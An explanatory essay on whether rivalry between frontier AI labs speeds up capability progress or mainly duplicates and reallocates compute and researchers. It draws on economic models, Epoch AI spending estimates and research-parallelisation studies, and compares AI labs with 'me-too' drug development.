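# Does competition between AI labs speed up the frontier, or only move effort around?

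## What does the argument say, and what would make it true?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have traded the lead since 2023, with Meta, xAI and Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot some distance behind. "Frontier" also refers to the work of improving on the best models, and a "lab" is any company, or division of a company, that trains models at or near that level. Labs compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors. Many people expect this competition to bring powerful AI sooner. Others think it mostly moves the same people and machines between firms, and that the best model improves no faster than it would have anyway.

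A lab's main input is compute, or computing capacity, measured in chips running over time. Chips differ in power, so analysts often count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of rival labs in which each lab divides its compute among three uses. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Capability research produces stronger models, and safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so a chip answering a customer's question cannot be used for research at the same time.

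Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using very large amounts of data, until the model performs well. The final training run produces the model that a lab releases. Before that, the lab runs many experiments, most of them smaller runs that test data, designs and methods. Research compute covers both the experiments and the final training run, but not inference. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Experiments are also the place to look for duplication, where several labs separately pay to learn the same thing.

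The frontier moves when someone finishes a model that is better than every earlier one. Epoch AI tracks this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Along the line of models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score rose by 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the best score among models of that kind has since risen by 14 points a year. The dispute is about the counterfactual pace, meaning how fast the frontier would have moved with less rivalry, which nobody can observe. If that pace is 13 points a year, rivalry hardly affects the timing of advanced AI, but if it is 7, rivalry has doubled the speed.

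### The common view and the reply to it

The common view is that each lab hurries because it expects the largest prize to go to whoever arrives first, and hurries more because the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, but the 18 months is an assumption Gan puts into the model.

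Lab leaders talk as if they accept this argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing capability work so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). The same month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But these leaders are interested parties. Blaming rivals would give them an excuse for their own speed, and critics of the pacing proposal warned that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbent firms.

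The reply begins with Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephone service until its breakup in 1984. Much of the progress in information technology came from Bell Labs, and an earlier breakup might have slowed that progress by scattering the money and the people. Applied to AI, the argument is that a leading model costs so much to train that several rivals spread the available capital thinly over similar projects. Cheap and open alternatives then push down profit margins, and investors who no longer expect a monopoly invest less and for shorter periods.

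*Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and renewable energy, formalizes the point about profits. In it, two developers first choose how capable a model to build and then set prices. Each can earn less from an extra step in capability than a lone developer would, because revenue rises more slowly when a rival is scaling too, and so has less reason to scale. The result covers the profit from selling a better model but not the prize for getting there first, which is the motive the common view relies on.

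The Bell Labs comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Dubach tells the story as a warning about commercial pressure and pairs it with Hassabis's remark that he would have "left AI in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, if ChatGPT had not forced him into a commercial race. If he is right, science lost something because rivalry pulled a strong research organisation towards chatbots, which would tend to make chatbots improve faster.

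Splitting a lab in two raises the same question on a small scale. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*, uses the founding of Anthropic as its example. The two halves may rush because they now compete. But they may also get less done in total, as in the extreme case where everyone works alone, and competition may favour straightforward engineering over the lucky discovery of a new approach. Competing labs may also stop publishing sooner, which slows everyone else. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pooled compute would speed up the merged project, but bureaucracy and a loss of innovation would slow it down, and Forethought does not claim to know which effect is larger.

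### How strong a claim?

It is easy to slide between three versions of the counterargument, and they need very different evidence.

The strongest version of the argument is that rivalry adds nothing to the pace, so today's best model would be just as good if there had been only one or two labs. For this to be true, higher prices or repeated experiments must cancel out all the extra money, chips and effort that rivalry brings to the frontier. A net gain through any one channel would refute it, unless a loss elsewhere offset that gain.

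A more moderate version of the argument is that competition does speed up the frontier, but by much less than one would expect from the spending. Evaluating this version requires knowing the size of each effect, which is harder to establish than its direction.

The mildest version of the argument is that competition speeds up AI progress but wastes some effort. That is true of most competitive industries. Drug companies, for instance, develop what critics call "me-too drugs", which work the same way as the first drug in their class. Someone who holds only this version agrees with the common view that competition brings powerful AI sooner, but thinks it takes more resources than necessary.

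### Three ways to go faster

Gan's model has an equation for the pace of capability that works well as a test:

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

K is a lab's total compute and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. φ is research productivity, which rises as models improve and help with the research. ε is a parallelisation exponent, usually below 1, that determines how much research output grows when research input grows. Gan assumes ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

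Rivalry can therefore speed up the frontier by raising K, x or φ. It raises K if it leads investors to fund, and chipmakers to build, capacity that would not otherwise exist, or if it draws in researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. It raises x if labs shift resources they already have towards capability research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, models this case. In the model, firms divide a fixed industry pool between speed and safety, and when the industry fragments, more of the pool goes to speed, so total speed rises. Rivalry raises φ if it makes each unit of research more productive, for example because separate teams try different ideas. Secrecy and duplication lower φ.

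The equation also shows how the three versions of the claim differ by degree. Suppose rivalry makes labs spend four times as much on research compute, but the extra demand doubles the price of a chip-hour, so they get only twice as much compute. With an exponent of one half, and with all the labs treated as one team for simplicity, the pace rises by 41 per cent. If a third of the experiments repeat what another lab has already learned, the gain falls to about 15 per cent, and if half do, there is no gain.

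Dividing research between labs also slows it. If one lab is split into two equal halves that share nothing, each half moves at 71 per cent of the old pace and would have to double its research compute to keep up with the original lab.

Of the three routes, the quantity of compute looks the most important at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the top models' performance to training compute. Compute for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth another factor of 7.5. The inference is weaker because the study counts only the compute used to train each model, not the compute used in the experiments behind it. Its data also stop just as reasoning models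 were arriving, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found progress two to three times faster among reasoning models than before them, so methods may matter more now than they did then.

### Where did the resource come from?

Rivalry fails the test in two common situations, when resources only move from one frontier lab to another and when prices rise but quantities don't. Meta's large offers to rival labs' researchers in 2025 could be an example of either, or of neither, depending on where the researchers came from and what they would have done otherwise.

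Reallocation means moving existing people, chips or money from one use to another without adding to the total. Showing that rivalry only reallocates does not settle the argument, as an invented example shows. A small world has 100 units of compute. Alder, the leading lab, uses 40 for research and Birch uses 20. The other 40 go to different AI work: ranking advertisements, answering customer-service calls and running university projects. The labs are equally productive and share nothing, the exponent is one half, and Alder's starting pace is set at 100.

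| What happens | Alder's units | Birch's units | Alder's pace | Birch's pace | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 100 | 71 | 85 |
| Birch outbids Alder for 10 units | 30 | 30 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Both labs pay double for the units they have | 40 | 20 | 100 | 71 | 85 |
| Alder takes 20 units from other AI work | 60 | 20 | 122 | 71 | 97 |
| Birch takes 20 units from other AI work | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

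When Birch outbids Alder, the frontier labs still have 60 units between them, but the leader slows down. When both pay double, the only effect is that the chip owners get richer. But when Alder takes 20 units from advertising, customer service and universities, the frontier moves 22 per cent faster, even though the world's supply of chips is still 100 units.

So where a resource comes from matters more than whether it is new. A researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another adds nothing to the frontier's total resources. One who moves there from a university does add to them, but the university loses a researcher. The same holds inside a company. A lab speeds up the frontier if it responds to a rival by moving chips from its chat service to research, but slows it down if it responds by giving customers more free use.

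### The leader and the average lab

In the last row of the table, Birch has doubled its research, the frontier labs together use a third more compute than before, and the average pace has risen from 85 to 100. But Alder still moves at 100, so the best available model doesn't get better any sooner, at least until Birch overtakes Alder or Alder learns something from Birch.

Catch-up is a follower's progress towards what the leader can already do. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute to gain on one with more: it can invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Only inventing better methods gives it a chance of overtaking. The other two mainly narrow the gap, although a lab that has caught up is better placed to get ahead later.

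Followers have closed much of the gap with the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines LM Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. These gaps would shrink if rivalry sped up every lab, followers most of all, but also if it sped up only the followers or if the leader slowed.

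Counting releases does not solve this problem. Epoch AI's table for the Capabilities Index lists about 230 models from February 2023 to August 2026, and only 23 of them form its record-setting trend lines. OpenAI released 14 of those, Google DeepMind five and Anthropic four. The rest, including every model from Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, scored no higher than an earlier model. Epoch AI points out that even among the record-setters, more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster.

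Spending and revenue are no better as measures. Spending is price times quantity, so AI investment can grow because labs buy more or because prices rise, and some of it goes to serving customers. Revenue is flawed too, because a lab can gain it at a rival's expense without creating new value, which economists call business stealing. A lab that wins a corporate customer from another lab reports growth and can afford more research, but the other lab can afford less.

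## How much of rival labs' research is duplicated?

Final training runs take up only a small share of AI labs' research compute, so most of any duplication must be in the work that comes before them. Even if several labs each train nearly the same model, removing the repeated final runs would free little of that compute.

### What labs spend on final runs

Epoch AI began by estimating that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024. Reporters had seen documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years, so the $1 billion was only part of that year's spending. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter, and outsiders don't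 know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each major model that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost anywhere from about $130 million to $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the models together is about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the $5 billion.

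OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined two much smaller Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both labs publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how many calculations each final run took. They converted these into chip-hours, assuming that the labs got 15 to 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed in ordinary training, and multiplied by an hourly price. To allow for the delay between paying for a model and releasing it, they matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later.

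| Lab | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of money. The shares of computation are probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs, restart failed jobs and look for bugs. The rest of the money also pays for things other than small experiments, such as generating artificial training data and training models that the lab never releases. The estimate counts a large unreleased model with the experiments, even though it would fit the idea that labs repeat each other's giant runs.

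Repeated final training runs can waste only a limited share of labs' research compute. Suppose five labs of equal size each spend 10 per cent of their research compute on identical final runs. Four of the runs are redundant, which wastes 8 per cent of the labs' combined research compute. With a parallelisation exponent of one half, moving that compute into useful experiments would speed up research by about 4 per cent. Very large runs are also rare. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a typical year since 2010 has had about three notable models with more than a tenth of the training compute of the largest one. And runs that were enormous in 2023 are now modest. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates above a million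 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the end of 2025, though that capacity also serves customers.

Outsiders cannot see labs' experiments. A released model gives some clues about the ideas a lab kept, but almost none about those it tried and dropped. Successful ideas spread through papers, products and gossip, while failures mostly stay private, so labs probably duplicate each other's failed experiments most. Two labs could each spend $50 million learning that the same promising method fails at large scale, and neither would know the other had done it.

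### Stepping on toes

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with making goods. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can at least double output, because the second factory can do exactly what the first does. But two research teams that do exactly the same work produce one discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. So extra research speeds up progress only if people can divide it into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

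The parallelisation exponent in Gan's equation, which economists usually write as λ (lambda), measures how much progress speeds up as research effort grows. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, and if λ is zero, extra effort adds nothing. Economists call the shortfall below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes research with an exponent below 1 as effort that "duplicates itself".

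Duplication is only one reason for a low exponent, though. Trammell points out that many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier steps, and that a large group must spend effort planning and learning from each other's results. These limits would slow even a lab with no rivals. An exponent of one half therefore doesn't mean that half of all research is repeated, and merging the labs would not raise it to 1.

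The best measurement comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors test their proposed changes on a shared system. The paper measured research by the number of tests per day, and progress by the fall in the computing power the program needs to play at a given strength. Using data for 2013 to 2024, it estimated that the rate of progress rose with the number of tests to the power of 0.39 (standard error 0.08), so doubling the number of tests made the program improve about 31 per cent faster. If testing had no effect on progress, a link this strong would turn up by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time.

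It is unclear whether the chess result overstates or understates duplication among AI labs. Stockfish's contributors can all see one another's tests, so secrecy cannot explain the low exponent, and labs that hide their results from each other might have an even lower one. But the contributors are all improving one program, while rival labs can pursue different designs. Erdil and colleagues also warn that people may run more tests when the prospects look good, in which case some of the link between research and progress comes from progress prompting more research.

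Estimates for other kinds of software are much weaker. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the average rate of progress over a period, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision from 2012 to 2022. They counted the people who had published in the field, began with a deliberately vague guess about the exponent, and updated it using that one figure.

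| Field | Central estimate of the exponent | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess, before any data | 1.00 | 0.08 to 12.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.65 |
| Linear programming | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.31 |

An exponent above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles the pace of research. The ranges are narrower than the starting guess, but each includes both heavy crowding and exponents above 1.

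More data of the same kind would not help much, because research and progress usually grow together. The standard model has a second exponent, β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and when growth is steady the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If a field's research grows by 20 per cent a year and its technology improves by 10 per cent, a λ of 1 fits with a β of 2, and a λ of one half fits equally well with a β of 1. In figures for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014, research and productivity move together so closely that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three for estimating λ. It was easier to estimate λ for chess because the amount of testing did not rise in step with the strength of the program.

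People who forecast AI progress choose very different exponents for how the pace of progress rises with research input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.40, the average of central estimates for three branches of AI research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote in a forum comment that he would use about 0.4, that some evidence may support values as low as 0.2, and that very little constrains the number. Gan's model of racing labs assumes 0.5. If research input quadruples, an exponent of 0.2 raises the pace by 32 per cent, an exponent of 0.4 raises it by 74 per cent, and an exponent of 1.4 makes it about seven times as fast.

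There is good reason to distrust the highest of these estimates. The three estimates that Chan and colleagues average come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which uses published papers to measure the amount of research. Ho and Whitfill admit that this misses a lot. For example, language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a model's layers, and that idea owes much to work on computer vision. Labs also use university research that nobody counts as theirs. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew while methods improved, so some of the gains credited to research may come from the extra compute.

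The chess figure is the only one with much data behind it, and an exponent somewhat below one half seems the most sensible guess for AI. At that value, doubling research would less than double progress. Extra research would still help, though, because it would add almost nothing only if the exponent were near zero.

### Why several labs might be better than one

Even research that looks redundant can be worth doing. If five labs each have a 20 per cent chance of making a certain breakthrough in any given year, and their bets are independent, so that one lab's failure doesn't change the others' chances, then the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If all five make the same bet, it works for all of them or for none, and the chance of success stays at 20 per cent. The average wait for the breakthrough is about a year and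 a half when the bets are independent and five years when they are the same.

Real labs fall somewhere in between. If the five labs split between two different bets, the chance of success is 36 per cent, and with three bets it is 49 per cent. In the chess result, an exponent of 0.39 means that five times as much research produces nearly twice the progress, which is roughly what the five labs get from two separate bets.

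It can also help for several labs to try the same idea, because one team can fail to make a good idea work. Suppose an idea has a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and each lab that tries a sound idea has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting it to work. One lab has a 20 per cent chance of success. Five labs have a 39 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, because they are unlikely to all fail if the idea is sound. An observer who counted experiments would call four-fifths of this work duplicated, even though the four extra attempts nearly double the chance of success.

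In *AgentRxiv* (2025), a small experiment that used AI agents in place of human researchers, one automated laboratory wrote 40 papers in about 51 hours for $92. Three such laboratories working in parallel, each writing 40 papers, cost $280 in total. They reached given levels of performance sooner, but got less for each dollar because some of their work overlapped. These laboratories could also read one another's results, which rival companies mostly cannot. A lab that badly wants to be first might pay more for speed, and the frontier would then move faster at greater expense.

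Parallel work is most useful when the people doing it think differently. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Such differences matter more as labs hand research to their own models. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a second lab with a different model may add more than we would expect from its size. It will add less if the two models were trained on similar data or on each other's outputs.

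### Do labs make the same bets?

Reasoning models are the best-known case of rival labs developing the same thing at about the same time. Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Anthropic had all released one by the end of February 2025, less than six months after OpenAI released its first. Chan and colleagues describe the main method behind these models, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics or programming, and learns from whether the attempts succeed.

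Luck cannot easily explain why so many labs succeeded so close together. If the five imaginary labs made independent bets, three or more of them would succeed in the same year only about 6 per cent of the time. Either the real labs were already working on the same idea, or the others learned what to do from OpenAI's release.

There is some evidence that rival labs drew on both their own earlier work and OpenAI's announcement. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published a way to train models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. But OpenAI's announcement was a valuable hint, because it made public that large-scale reinforcement learning had worked and that results kept improving with more of it. OpenAI did hide the model's raw reasoning from users. Only the labs' internal records from 2024 could settle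 how much each lab owed to its own earlier work.

If the labs were developing reasoning models independently, several of them paid for the same discovery, and OpenAI's lead brought the models forward by perhaps a few months. If they followed OpenAI, there was less duplication, because OpenAI paid for most of the discovery and the others spent much less to reproduce it. But progress then depended more on one lab choosing the right approach.

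Following a rival into reasoning models probably took little compute, at least for a lab that already had a good ordinary model. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for each early reasoning model took 1 to 30 per cent of the compute used to train the model it started from. DeepSeek likewise made its reasoning model, R1, by training its existing V3 model further. It then published its method, which spared later labs some of the same experiments.

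### What followers can skip

Denain and Wu describe several ways a lab behind the frontier can learn from the leaders without repeating their experiments. It can read what they publish and listen to rumours about the rest. It can study how a rival's model behaves to work out how the rival built it, or train its own model on the rival's outputs (distillation). Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done, because the follower can then stop spreading its effort over methods that may never work.

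If this saves much compute, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, having spent 23 per cent on final runs against OpenAI's 10 per cent. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation, involving more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai is also a follower with a small budget, but it spent only 12 per cent on final runs, close to OpenAI's share.

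Three labs are too few to settle the question, and two details weaken the comparison further. About 40 per cent of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers the computing services it bought from other companies but not the research hardware it owns. Its true spending on research compute is therefore probably higher and its share for final runs lower, which would take it even further from the prediction.

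Even accurate figures for the share of research compute that many more labs use for experiments would not show how much of that work is duplicated. A follower that uses nine-tenths of its research compute for experiments may be rediscovering what OpenAI learned a year earlier, or it may be trying ideas that nobody else has tried. Only the new ideas could move the frontier, but spending on both looks the same in a stock-exchange filing.

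A follower can copy a method that worked, but it rarely learns which methods failed, so it may still have to rule some of them out itself. The leading labs have no one ahead of them to copy. When OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic look for the next improvement at the same time, each has to find out for itself what works, and their experiments are the most expensive. Any costly duplication is therefore more likely to be among these three than among the labs that follow them.

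## Are near-identical chatbots like "me-too" drugs?

Labs run most of their experiments in private, but anyone can compare the chatbots they release. If rivals keep making much the same product, the AI industry may resemble the drug industry, where companies develop "me-too" drugs (economists call them follow-on drugs). Researchers have argued for decades about whether these drugs waste money. They have development dates and prices for many of the drugs, but nobody has similar data for AI experiments.

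### How alike are the leading chatbots?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them on an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic led the ranking in late October 2026 and still led three weeks later, when *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked OpenAI's newest model second.

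| Lab | Best model, late October 2026 | Score | Best model, mid-November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |

In November only five points separated the three labs. Anthropic's best score had risen by seven points in three weeks with its latest release, which was more than its lead over Google DeepMind.

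Models with similar total scores can still differ in their strengths and in what they cost to use. GPT-6.2 Astra led on tests of robotics and of building interactive 3D scenes, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on factual knowledge and hard physics problems. The two have the same list price, but Fable 5.2 writes so much that it cost more per task than any of the other 72 models in the comparison, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering.

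Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Across 71 models, pairs picked the same one 60 per cent of the time on average. More accurate models had more closely matched errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, though, because a tempting wrong answer would attract people too.

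Models agreed even more in a test on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent right. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so some other model had the right answer to most of the questions the best model missed, though a few of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

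The evidence that chatbots give similar answers to open-ended questions is weaker than it first appeared. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 questions with no single right answer and scored how close the replies were in meaning. Replies from different models averaged 71 to 82 per cent similarity. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that two replies to the same question typically score about 70 per cent even when they express different ideas. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80 per cent of the replies compared it to a river, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

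The leading chatbots are close substitutes for many everyday purposes, but "near-identical" is too strong, because a customer with a specialised job has reason to prefer one over another. Similar answers also don't prove that labs did the same research. Models trained on much the same public text could give similar answers even if their makers used different methods.

### How long does a lead last?

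GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the top model has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept the lead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for a little over three months. The 17 changes include any time a lab overtook its own earlier model.

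Labs further back also caught up quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on LM Arena by November 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

Release dates are an imperfect guide to when a lab learned how to do something. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after another lab took first place. If those updates were nearly ready anyway, rivalry changed their release dates more than the speed of research.

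As with reasoning models, a short lead may mean that rivals copied the leader quickly or that they were already close behind. The same question has come up in the drug industry.

### The quarrel over follow-on drugs

Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that drug companies concentrate on variations of top-selling drugs when they should be looking for new ones. In 2002 she and Arnold Relman proposed that the US Food and Drug Administration should require companies to compare a new drug with existing drugs of the same type, and should base approval partly on whether the new drug added something useful. Companies would then have "no incentive to turn out me-too drugs", they wrote, and would have to look for more innovative ones.

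Defenders of me-too drugs point first to lower prices. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, cite an earlier study of 20 drugs that joined existing classes between 1995 and 1999. On average, these drugs cost 26 per cent less than the price leader in their class and 14 per cent less than the class average. But *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a literature review, cites studies suggesting that prices fall only after the third entrant, because the earliest rivals compete on quality.

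Later drugs can also be better. Lovastatin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, reached the American market in 1987. Atorvastatin (Lipitor) followed in 1996, lowered cholesterol more at the usual doses and became the world's best-selling drug. But statins also support the critics' case. *Raltegravir, elvitegravir, and metoogravir*, a review of HIV drugs, notes that companies had put six statins on the market without any large randomised trial comparing how well equivalent doses prevented vascular disease.

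Patients respond differently to drugs in the same class, so a second drug can help if the first one doesn't work, though the benefit varies. *Entry in the ADHD Drugs Market* estimated that Concerta and Adderall XR, which delivered existing drugs in new ways, were worth about $137 and $123 per child per year to the families who used them. Two other new treatments, Methylin ER and Metadate CD, failed to create a new niche.

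The FDA's ratings suggest that neither side is wholly right. DiMasi and Paquette found that the FDA gave about a third of follow-on drugs a priority rating, which means it expected them to improve on existing treatment. It expected the other two-thirds to add little when it reviewed them.

### Imitation or a race?

Angell's criticism assumes that companies see a drug succeed and then copy it. DiMasi and Paquette tested that assumption on 72 drug classes whose first drug won American approval between 1960 and 1998. For each of the 235 follow-on drugs approved in those classes by 2003, they checked how far along it was in development when the first drug in its class was approved.

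| When the first drug in the class won approval | Follow-on drugs already tested in people | Follow-on drugs already in phase III trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 96% | 67% |

By the late 1990s, two-thirds of follow-on drugs had reached Phase III, the large, expensive final trials, before any drug in their class was on sale. The median time that the first drug in a class had the market to itself fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a rival that arrives a year later cannot be a copy of a proven success. DiMasi and Paquette concluded that most follow-on drugs had lost a race to be first.

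Later work from the same research centre, at Tufts University, supports this conclusion. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) added patent filing dates, covered five decades of new drug classes, and also found that development looked more like a race than imitation. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports a Tufts study of 40 newer classes. In classes where the first drug was approved between 2005 and 2011, 90 per cent of the later rivals had already begun trials in people by the time of that approval. Drug companies help to fund the centre, and the industry's trade association paid for part of the 2011 study, although its authors say they worked independently.

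The design of the 2004 study probably exaggerates the most recent figures. A class that opened in 1998 had only five years to gain follow-on drugs before the count ended, but a company that started copying in 1998 would have needed at least ten. DiMasi and Paquette reply that firms have little reason to enter so late, when several rivals are already selling and generics are on the way. The classes that opened from 1985 to 1989 are a fairer test, because they had at least 14 years to attract imitators. Even in those classes, companies had begun testing two-thirds of the follow-on drugs in people before the first drug in the class was approved.

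These drugs were developed in a race, but that doesn't mean the money was well spent. The loser of a race pays for nearly all the same research as the winner, while an imitator can at least avoid the winner's mistakes. To defend the spending, one has to argue that nobody knew who would win. Only about one in ten drug candidates wins approval, so several attempts are more likely to produce a success than one, as in AI research. The gain is limited because drugs in a class share a mechanism, and if it doesn't work in people, they all fail.

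Racing can also bring the first drug to patients sooner. DiMasi and Paquette found that the first drug approved was often not the first to enter human trials. In those cases, patients would have waited longer if only the earliest starter had been working on the problem.

### Why companies choose safe projects

Companies could still be racing towards targets that are too cautious. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how much of each new drug candidate's chemical structure overlapped with earlier candidates. More than 15 per cent of candidates shared over four-fifths of their structure with an earlier one. A candidate that was one standard deviation more novel was 24 per cent less likely to win approval, but its patents were worth about 10 per cent more.

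To find out why companies don't pursue more novel drugs, Krieger and colleagues studied Medicare Part D, which extended prescription coverage for older Americans. It brought a windfall to companies whose drugs were sold to the elderly and had years of patent protection left. Those companies then developed more novel drugs for patients of all ages, which suggests they were responding to the money and not just to demand from the elderly. Each 10 per cent rise in a company's research spending brought 10 to 16 per cent more novel candidates, but at most 3 per cent more derivative ones.

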